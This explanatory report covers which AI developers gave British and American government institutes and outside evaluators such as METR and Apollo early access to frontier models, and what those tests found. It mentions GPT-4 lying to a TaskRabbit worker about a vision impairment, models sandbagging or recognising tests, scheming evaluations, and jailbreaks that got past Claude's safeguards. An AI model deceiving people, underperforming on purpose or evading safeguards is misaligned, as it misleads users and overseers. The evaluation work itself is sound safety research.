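# Which AI developers let governments and outside evaluators test their models before release

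## What pre-deployment access is, who tests, and what the public record shows

Pre-deployment access is permission for someone outside an AI developer to test a model before its public release. The models concerned are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2023, several developers have given early access to government institutes in Britain and the United States and to a small group of independent testing organisations. Almost all of this access has been voluntary, so the developer decides who tests the model, when, and how much they see.

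### Why anyone tests before release

Developers have advantages over outsiders in testing their own models, because they know how they built them and can look inside them. But they also have a market incentive to press ahead whatever the results, as Time's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025) pointed out. An outsider can check the developer's claims without that conflict of interest, which is the first benefit listed in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from the first year of Britain's testing institute. A government tester may also know things that the developer does not, and the think tank CEPA mentions national security information in particular. For example, someone who knows where real weapons programmes get stuck can check whether a model would help at that point.

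Testing a model before release lets the developer respond to problems before the public has access. The developer can train the model to refuse more requests, strengthen the filters around it, block attacks that testers found could get past the safeguards, offer it to fewer customers or postpone the launch. After release, the developer can still repair a model that runs on its own servers, but users have the faulty version in the meantime. It cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters (the weights) anyone can download. Early results also give governments time to prepare their own defences, even if the developer changes nothing.

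AISI considered the science too young for a clean result to certify that a model is safe. It is also hard to see how much difference the testing has made. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before deployment, citing the annual report of its own parent department. But Time noted in January 2025 that the institute often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them.

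### The testers

The UK institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has more than 100 technical staff. It tests whether models can be misused in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, whether they can act without supervision, and how strong their safeguards are. Time reported that it had £100 million in public funding.

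The institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. It also says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or action if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Most leading developers are in any case American or Chinese. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of the dangers of advanced AI, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

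The US institute dates from the same period. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The latest name probably follows from an executive order of late September 2026 that directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reported. The institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American agreements with developers are also voluntary, and by November 2026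 the institute had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, if the aggregator Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* is right.

METR is an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities. It focuses mainly on how far an AI system can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI.

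Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Apollo is therefore studying what a model tends to do, while METR mostly studies what a model is able to do. Testing for scheming requires different evidence, because a model that conceals an aim is unlikely to state it in its final answer.

The most important commercial tester for this report is Irregular, which specializes in cybersecurity. Developers use such specialists partly to check their own results and partly to supply skills or staff they lack. All these kinds of outside evaluators lack public authority and depend on the terms the developer accepts. They have usually received one model at a time. A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with continuing access.

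### How much a tester can see

Access depth means how much a tester can see and use. There is no agreed scale for it. Hurel and colleagues use a scale from Jacob Charnock and others, which runs from black-box access (the tester sends queries and reads answers) through grey-box access (a partial view of the internals) to white-box access (weights, architecture, training data and development documents). A scale with smaller steps is more useful for comparing actual tests.

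With query-only access, the shallowest level, the tester writes prompts and reads the replies, much as a customer would. This is enough to find out how the model behaves for an ordinary user, which requests it refuses, and whether familiar tricks for getting around refusals (jailbreaks) work.

If a tester with this access asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen and the model declines, the tester still does not know whether the model could have given useful instructions. That matters more than the refusal, because somebody may find a jailbreak a month after launch. The tester can try to break the safeguards first, but this takes time, and failing to break them shows little about what the model could do without them.

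A reduced-safeguard version is a copy of the model with its refusals or filters weakened or removed. The tester makes the same request, gets a direct answer, and has an expert judge whether the answer would help anyone. Testing how well the safeguards hold requires the ordinary version, so a thorough test uses both.

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Developers often hide it from ordinary users or show only a summary. The raw trace can reveal that the model recognised the exercise as a test or deliberately gave a poor answer. It may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but it gives evaluators such as Apollo evidence that the answer alone cannot.

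Fine-tuning means further training a model on examples the tester chooses, such as questions and answers in the field being tested. It shows what a determined user with money and skill could get out of a model that looks harmless in its standard form. AISI combined fine-tuning with software tools and careful prompting, but admitted that its testing was still far from showing the most a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

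Access to internal documents and staff lets a tester check the developer's reasoning. The documents may include the developer's test results, its threat models and the rationale for its design. The tester can use them to judge whether the internal tests were sound and whether the safety claims follow from them, and can ask the people who ran the tests about what the documents leave out. These steps are only roughly ordered, since a developer may show a tester its internal reports and still refuse to allow fine-tuning.

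The deepest level of access is to the model's weights. Time reported that the British government asked for them in its 2023 negotiations, and that the companies considered the request a nonstarter because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would have encouraged others to ask.

Stephen Casper and co-authors argue in a 2024 conference paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that rigorous audits may need white-box access together with information about how the developer built and trained the model. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, testers who can only query a model can try a limited number of inputs, their own assumptions shape which ones they try, and they may mistake the cause of the model's behaviour because they do not know its design.

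The objection to giving evaluators more access is that it creates security risks. Hurel and colleagues rated each type of access by the harm that a thief, an insider or a careless evaluator could do with it. They rated permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous overall and queries as among the least, though a rival can still collect answers in bulk and train a copy on them. After Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, the complete model, including its weights, soon leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

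The RUSI paper mostly proposes ordinary computer security measures, such as sealed environments for work on weights, hardware keys, and credentials that expire automatically. It bases its ratings on published research, known incidents and the judgement of 39 experts, some of them from the developers, and describes the ratings as indicative. Google supported the project, which did not cover government testers. The paper asks evaluators to request only the access that a given test needs, and developers to provide that much while making anything further hard to extract. It does not conclude that developers should keep evaluators out. It also notes that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access", a term that still has no settled meaning.

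### How long a tester has

The testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the model's release. A short window limits the value of deep access, because the more revealing tests are slow. AISI described a pilot scheme in which automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results raise concern, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work and some expert probing. Full expert attacks, and trials that measure whether people perform a harmful task better with the model's help, can take several more weeks. AISI called the scheme an ideal it had not yet reached. On this timetable, a tester with one week can run the automated tests and little else, and any serious warning from them would arrive around the time of release.

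Testing windows are hard to compare for two reasons. The tester may have worked on a checkpoint, a version saved during training, and the developer may have changed the model afterwards. Some developers also give selected customers access before the general public, so testing can happen before the public release but after the first outside use.

### What the record can prove

Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and risks at launch. These are useful public records, but the developer writes them and chooses which testers to mention. Little is public about the agreements behind the tests. The website AI Directory, a minor source, describes the American agreements as not fully public. Testers cannot easily supply the missing information because they also have confidentiality obligations. The UK institute has withheld results,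 citing security and intellectual property.

In January 2026, a member of Parliament noted in a written question that Google DeepMind had given the UK institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it is testing or has received, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the exchange.

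His answer does not imply a no, because it covered all four companies alike, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already said in their own launch documents that the institute tested earlier models. The government also does not apply the rule strictly. In October 2026 Narayan himself announced that the institute was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, without naming other models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

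In an older case, the institute tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, but no one reported this until January 2025, when Time did, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Until then, anyone relying on the public record would have wrongly concluded that Google had not given the institute access.

Access counts as confirmed only where the developer, the tester or a government has said publicly that the tester had the model before its public release. It counts as reported where journalists rely on unnamed people, as with Gemini Ultra. Without a public statement or such a report, readers can't tell whether the developer refused, the institute never asked, or a test took place that nobody disclosed. Calling it a refusal requires separate evidence, which is rare. One example is a letter published in September 2026, in which the UK institute wrote that, according to Anthropic,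 no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model.

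## The 2023 Bletchley testing pledge and who had kept it by mid-2024

Outside evaluators were testing frontier models before Britain had an institute for it. The best-documented early case is GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was released to the public in March 2023. In the months between, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in the model. It also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, early access to the model. ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, was renamed METR later in 2023.

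### What ARC Evals received

ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help. Its researchers gave the model a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing before acting, and pass work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself more robust. Separate tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding the program's traces on the current one. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own, according to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

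ARC had access to several early versions of the model. These probably included the version with only minimal safeguards that the wider group of experts used, since ARC's access was part of the same programme. But ARC could not fine-tune any of them, and it never tested the version that OpenAI released.

OpenAI acknowledged that this mattered. The released model could take in longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and a lack of those abilities had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC still needed to test the final version, and to do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" of the risk. It published that statement with the model, so the judgement had not yet been made at launch. OpenAI gave no dates for ARC's work, so the length of the testing window is unknown.

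In a famous episode from the test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a paper that looks back on the case, points out that the researchers supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone, although many readers thought the model had planned this itself. The system card also lists the use of such services among the tasks ARC tested. The model seems to have come up with the lie itself, though it did so after being prompted to reason out loud.

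ARC Evals also had early access to Anthropic's Claude, according to its own description of its work, archived on the Longterm Wiki. Much less is public about that test. The team's fullest account of its methods is *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, December 2023), which describes how four simple agents built on language models performed on 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on harder ones.

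Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged that these tests gave little assurance. They expected that fine-tuning could produce much more competent agents, even if it was not aimed at replication. They also warned that the tests could not rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation of models, such as one with 100 times the effective computing power, without further tests during training. Testers who receive a nearly finished model a few weeks before launch cannot run those further tests.

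### The promises of 2023

The British government received its first promise of access after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed AI with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street in May 2023, as Time reported. In June Sunak told London Tech Week, an industry conference, that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, described this as early access to new foundation models for British researchers.

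Sunak's phrase was ambiguous, because a government team can have priority over other researchers and still receive a model on the same day as the public. The companies had also agreed to the idea before settling what it involved. Shortly before the November summit, officials were still negotiating over how they might examine the models, according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*.

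On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", as quoted by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. In the longer text, they committed to "internal and external red teaming" (attempts by testers to make a system fail or misbehave) in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

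KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* noted that this was the first time all seven companies had committed to let outside experts test their systems before release. The promise was also clearer than anything they later endorsed at Bletchley, because the companies themselves committed to act by a deadline, the release of their systems. But it did not mention government testers, so a company could keep it by hiring a contractor, and OpenAI could argue that its work with ARC already met the standard.

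The commitment also covered fewer models than the headline suggested, because an accompanying document limited it to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company whose new model only matched GPT-4 had therefore not committed to having it tested. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the commitments also did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

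The UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about AI risk. The testing pledge came from a smaller session on the second day. The session's chair published the outcome as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in the name of ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not among the ten countries.

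According to the statement, the participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. Developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety testing. Governments recognise a growing role in seeing that external evaluations take place, and these evaluations "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, whose first milestone was to have its evaluation process ready for models due out in 2024.

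### Whether any company bound itself

The published statement is a chair's summary of a discussion and has no signatures. It does not commit any company to giving a model to a government. It sets no dates or minimum testing window, and it does not specify what access testers should get.

The statement's wording further weakens the British claim, because the governments acknowledged a role in evaluating frontier models "developed within their countries". Of the ten names on the list, only Google DeepMind had its headquarters in Britain. The statement adds that this does not change governments' responsibility to protect their citizens where a model is deployed, which gives Britain an interest in American models but no right to see them before release.

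The UK government described the outcome in stronger terms than the statement itself did. Its web page introducing the statement, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), says the countries and companies "have agreed to collaborate" on testing. In its press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models before and after release. He added that until then only the companies had tested the safety of their new models, which overlooked ARC's work on GPT-4.

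The same press release quoted the heads of two of the companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see Britain launch the institute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he looked forward to "partnering closely". Neither mentioned handing over models. On the day of the agreement, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

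Later accounts went further, and they disagree about who had promised. Another Time article counted nine companies that agreed to give government institutes access to their models for testing before deployment. Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* also named nine, leaving out xAI. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, attributed a commitment on pre-release access to just four companies (Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic) and dated it to before the summit. This much disagreement makes it unlikely that a single signed document existed.

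The companies plausibly promised more than the statement records. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote in February 2024 that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson that month called access before deployment one of the key agreements that companies "signed up to" at the summit. Both had a motive to make the deal sound firm, but they were also closer to the private talks than outside commentators were. The companies quoted in Sunak's press release also allowed their quotes to appear alongside his description of the deal.

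Even so, Hogarth's sentence is about what governments should do, and does not say that each company would submit every new model to Britain. The public evidence supports only the claim that the companies endorsed government testing before release and said they would work towards it. They may have given firmer assurances in private, but without the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether those covered every model or how early the institute would receive each one. The documents therefore do not establish that any company broke a commitment, although some companies did not do what Sunak had told the public they would do.

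### Gemini Ultra and the complaints of February 2024

Google's Gemini, announced in December 2023, was the first test of the pledge. Google released two smaller versions at once and held back the most powerful, Ultra, until early 2024. Milmo (2023) reported in *Google releases new AI model with claim it can outperform ChatGPT* that Google was in discussions with the UK institute about testing Ultra. Hassabis said the company was discussing how it wanted the institute to run the tests, so Google was helping to decide how its own model would be tested. The smaller versions were not included in the tests.

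In early February 2024 the institute announced in its third progress report that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment, according to Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024). The same week the Financial Times reported that the institute had access to unreleased models, including Ultra. Google released Ultra on 8 February. Since Google and the institute were still discussing terms in early December, the institute probably had the model for about two months at most before release, and perhaps much less. The access was therefore public from the week of the launch, a year before Time's account.

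Most of what is known about the work comes from outlets that relayed the Financial Times story. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* reports that the testers focused on misuse, especially in cybersecurity, and drew on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Government contracts showed spending on tests of jailbreaking and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim). Google DeepMind acknowledged working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment. Nobody disclosed what access the institute had to Ultra or what it found.

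*AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) summarises the report, which was mainly about the companies' impatience. They wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, and they urged it to work faster. People close to the companies stressed that the law did not require the firms to change or delay a product because of the results.

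These were reasonable questions, since a developer planning a launch needs to know whether to set aside one week or two months. Companies were still asking them three months after Bletchley, which shows how much the summit had left open. The government answered only the second question, and loosely. It said it would share findings "as appropriate" and would expect a developer to act on any risks before launching. Yet the institute had disclaimed any responsibility for release decisions, as Out-Law News reported in November.

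### Politico's report and the replies

In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. Four people close to the matter said OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access to the new models they were about to release. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without prior British testing. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the story, only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release.

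Two executives responded on the record with different arguments. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to each country running its own tests. He told Politico that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

Clegg had a point about duplication. The Bletchley statement listed ten countries and the EU, and a developer that had to undergo a separate test for each would have struggled to launch anything. Britain and the United States had just tried to address this by signing a memorandum in April under which their institutes would work interoperably on testing. But duplication was a weak reason for Meta to withhold a model that spring, because the US institute was only a few months old and had no published access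 agreement with any developer. Its first published agreements, in August 2024, were with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." He added that Anthropic was working with the institute on how it might be done. The GPT-4 test gives some idea of the difficulty. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a tester who wants several weeks must either accept an earlier version or ask the company to delay releasing a finished one. But Google had found a way to do it for Ultra, and Clark did not claim that Anthropic had tried with Claude 3 and failed.

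The institute did not respond to Politico's claims company by company. In the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published just before the next summit in May, Hogarth wrote that "we ran our tests on a frontier model before it was deployed", which the chancellor had already announced in the spring budget. He also described "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before deployment and said details would follow. The singular "a frontier model" fits Politico's account that only one developer had kept the pledge, but does not prove it, because the institute may have been testing other models it could not yet mention.

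Hogarth's description of Bletchley had also softened. In February he said the companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release. In May he said the leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", which is close to the wording of the official summary, though he still referred to a "testing agreement".

Along with the progress report, the institute published its first technical results, from April tests of models that were already public and that it could test without special permission from the developers. Even basic jailbreaks got past the models' safeguards. Earlier access for the institute might have let the developers fix this before millions of people were using the models. The institute declined to name the models or the companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, so readers still could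 not tell from the results which developers were cooperating.

### Seoul and the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies made pledges in their own names by joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all the companies from the Bletchley list and newcomers such as Samsung, IBM and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them. They also agreed to consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by independent evaluators, their home governments or other bodies those governments approved, and to explain publicly how, "if at all", they involved outsiders in assessing risk.

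The Seoul commitments specified more exactly than the Bletchley statement what a developer should publish, but they were hardly stronger on giving outsiders access to models. A company could comply by explaining that it involved no one from outside. The commitments also referred to home governments, meaning the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, which was close to Clegg's position. An American developer could treat the US institute as its natural tester and not deal with the British one at all.

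Anthropic nevertheless had the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 20 June 2024, about two months after Clark's remark to Politico. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes an August post in which Clark confirmed the test. Anthropic said at the launch that the British testers had passed their results to the US institute under the April memorandum. This partly answered Clegg's complaint about hoops, since two governments could use the same test.

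This evidence is firmer than the evidence for Gemini Ultra because Anthropic itself named the model and the tester. But Anthropic did not publish how long the testing lasted or how much access the tester had, so the test may have been anything from a few days of automated questions to a thorough examination.

By the end of June 2024, the public record showed one early test of a Google model and one of an Anthropic model. Nothing public contradicted Politico's report about OpenAI and Meta. Neither the institute nor the press had reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection, Mistral or xAI had allowed or refused a test, and some of them may have had no new frontier model to offer. In November 2024, officials announced that the institute had tested 16 models in its first year, one of them from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). That total probably includes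 the public models from the April exercise, so it doesn't show how many developers had given access before release.

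## The 2024 US agreements and the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

A memorandum dated 1 April 2024 let British testers share their results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the US government. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed it so that their countries' AI safety institutes could carry out the Bletchley commitments, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The institutes would test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The UK government published a note on the memorandum's key elements the next day, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024).

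Sharing access was probably the hardest of these to deliver. The partnership was between two governments, but companies owned the models, so an institute could presumably share access to a model only if its developer agreed.

In October and November 2024, the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore practised joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that was already public. Their experts met every week and ran three standard benchmarks, in mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US institute, they recognised that two of these were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to learn how to run a test together and did not expect new results.

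### What Anthropic and OpenAI signed

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give the institute access to its "major new models" before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also collaborate on research into how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the UK institute.

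The agreements were firmer than anything from Bletchley because each company had signed its own document with a named government tester, with access to begin before release. But the announcement didn't define "major new model", so it was unclear whether an upgrade to an existing model would count. It also didn't set a minimum testing period or specify which version the institute would receive and whether testers could fine-tune it.

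The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson reported. A company that delivered a model late or not at all would have faced embarrassment but no penalty. Neither the institute nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda, so outsiders depend on the institute's short description of them. Such a document can be published, as the British government later showed with its *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, which states that it is voluntary and not legally binding.

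The timing of the agreements may have suited OpenAI. That same week, the California legislature passed SB-1047, a bill that would have imposed penalties on developers of frontier models. OpenAI had written to lawmakers with concerns about it. When the agreements were announced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was important for this to happen "at the national level", which Jackson read as a veiled criticism of the bill. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) also discussed the agreements in the context of the growing push for regulation. OpenAI could cite a voluntary federal agreement when it argued against state law, though this does not prove that it signed because of the bill.

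### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after the agreements. In its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, Anthropic confirmed that both institutes had tested the model before release and mentioned a separate assessment by METR. The institutes published their findings on 19 November. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time they had shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model.

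Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. The tests covered four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. For comparison, the institutes used the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, all of them already public.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then called, wrote in their full report that they had a "limited period" of access, but did not give the number of days. If the US institute's access began only after it signed the agreement, it had the model for at most 54 days. The institutes tested a pre-deployment version and warned that an updated version might give different results, but they did not describe how the version they tested differed from the one Anthropic released.

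Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task and a list of tools, carried out its proposed action in a sealed environment, showed it the result, and repeated this until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff first tried the set-up on practice tasks and fixed problems that limited the model's performance, but the British testers found some severe errors in their cyber set-up only after the full run and had to correct them. In their software tests, they attempted some tasks fewer times than intended.

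In the cyber tests, the model had to find a hidden piece of text in a target system. The British testers had 47 of these puzzles, 32 of them private, and their experts graded each by the skill it required. The upgraded model solved 36% of the 14 puzzles at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The June version solved 29%, which was one puzzle fewer. The US institute ran 40 public challenges, on which the upgraded model did slightly worse than the best comparison model, but the difference was smaller than the measurement error.

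The British testers also checked how much human help the model needed on puzzles it had failed. In one case, a tester told the model which strategy to use and supplied part of the code, but it still could not produce a working attack. The check is useful because a real attacker would work alongside the model, but it covered only three puzzles.

The US institute tested the model's biology skills with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did much worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use biological software. The institute acknowledged that these questions covered ordinary research and did not test knowledge of biological weapons. The UK institute chose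 not to publish its biology findings, so the public results do not show what the model knows about biological weapons, the most important question in this area.

Both institutes got past the model's safeguards. US testers used variants of publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with most harmful requests in every category they tried. British testers found that an attack they had written for the June version also worked unchanged on the new one. They concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same of other companies' models. The UK institute had also tested the June version before its release, but the report doesn't give the date of the attack or state whether Anthropic already knew about it.

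### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. The institutes published their results on 18 December and again gave no details of their access except that it was for a limited period. OpenAI confirmed in its system card that both institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model", but did not include their findings. METR and Apollo tested o1 separately.

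This time the institutes tested o1's abilities in cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* compares the results with those of o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes didn't test o1's safeguards, and they didn't explain why not. One likely reason is that OpenAI had given them an early version without all the protections planned for release, so the results would have shown little about the safeguards in the public product.

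The early version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which is a serious problem for a test of agents. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but these changes probably did not fix everything. In one set of tasks that relied on sometimes faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. It seems unlikely that the newer model was so much worse. The institutes wrote that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version of o1.

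In the full report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that the short testing window kept the UK testers from assessing the upper limit of the model's cyber abilities. On one point, the testers had to rely on earlier work with o1-preview and wrote that o1 could probably do what o1-preview had done.

The US institute brought in more help for this test. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's attempts at the cyber challenges and judged how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. A government can get help from such experts more easily than a developer can, but the published results do not show how much their advice changed the conclusions.

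o1's clearest advance was in the US cyber test, where it solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, and three more in cryptography that none of them had. In biology it was roughly level with the best comparison models. It matched the human experts on cloning questions when the US testers took its most frequent answer over 20 attempts at each question. But it generally did worse when they removed the multiple-choice options from some of the sequence questions, so part of its score probably came from ruling out wrong answers.

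The table gives the main scores from both exercises. A cyber challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
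| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the machine-learning test, 0% means no improvement on the starting model and 100% matches the best human result. Two figures are uncertain because the full reports are internally inconsistent. The o1 report lists the model's apprentice-level score as 46% in its summary but 36% in its results section, and NIST's own summary also lists 36%. The Claude report lists both 48% and 46% for the best comparison model in machine learning.

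The scores from the two exercises are not directly comparable. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% at apprentice level in the November report and 46% in the December one. In the machine-learning test, its score fell from 57% to 49%, and that of the June version of Sonnet, which had not changed, fell from 46% to 30%. The US institute had changed the limits on its agents between the tests, which probably explains some of these differences. Since an unchanged model's score could fall 16 points in a month, most of the gaps in the table are too small to show that one model was more dangerous than another.

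The scores are now out of date. The research group Epoch AI ranked o1 first of the 86 models it tracked at the time of o1's release, and later 124th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *o1*.

### Whether the tests affected the releases

The institutes gave each company their initial findings before it released the model. This is the strongest evidence that the tests could have made a difference, because the company still had the chance to act. But neither report records whether the company strengthened the model's safeguards in response, postponed the launch, or did nothing. The public could not press either company to act on the findings before release, because the reports came out four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

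The capability results gave little reason to delay either release. Both models performed about as well as publicly available models, except that o1 solved additional cryptography challenges. The findings on Sonnet's safeguards were more worrying, but other companies' models had similar weaknesses, so holding back one model would not have removed the danger.

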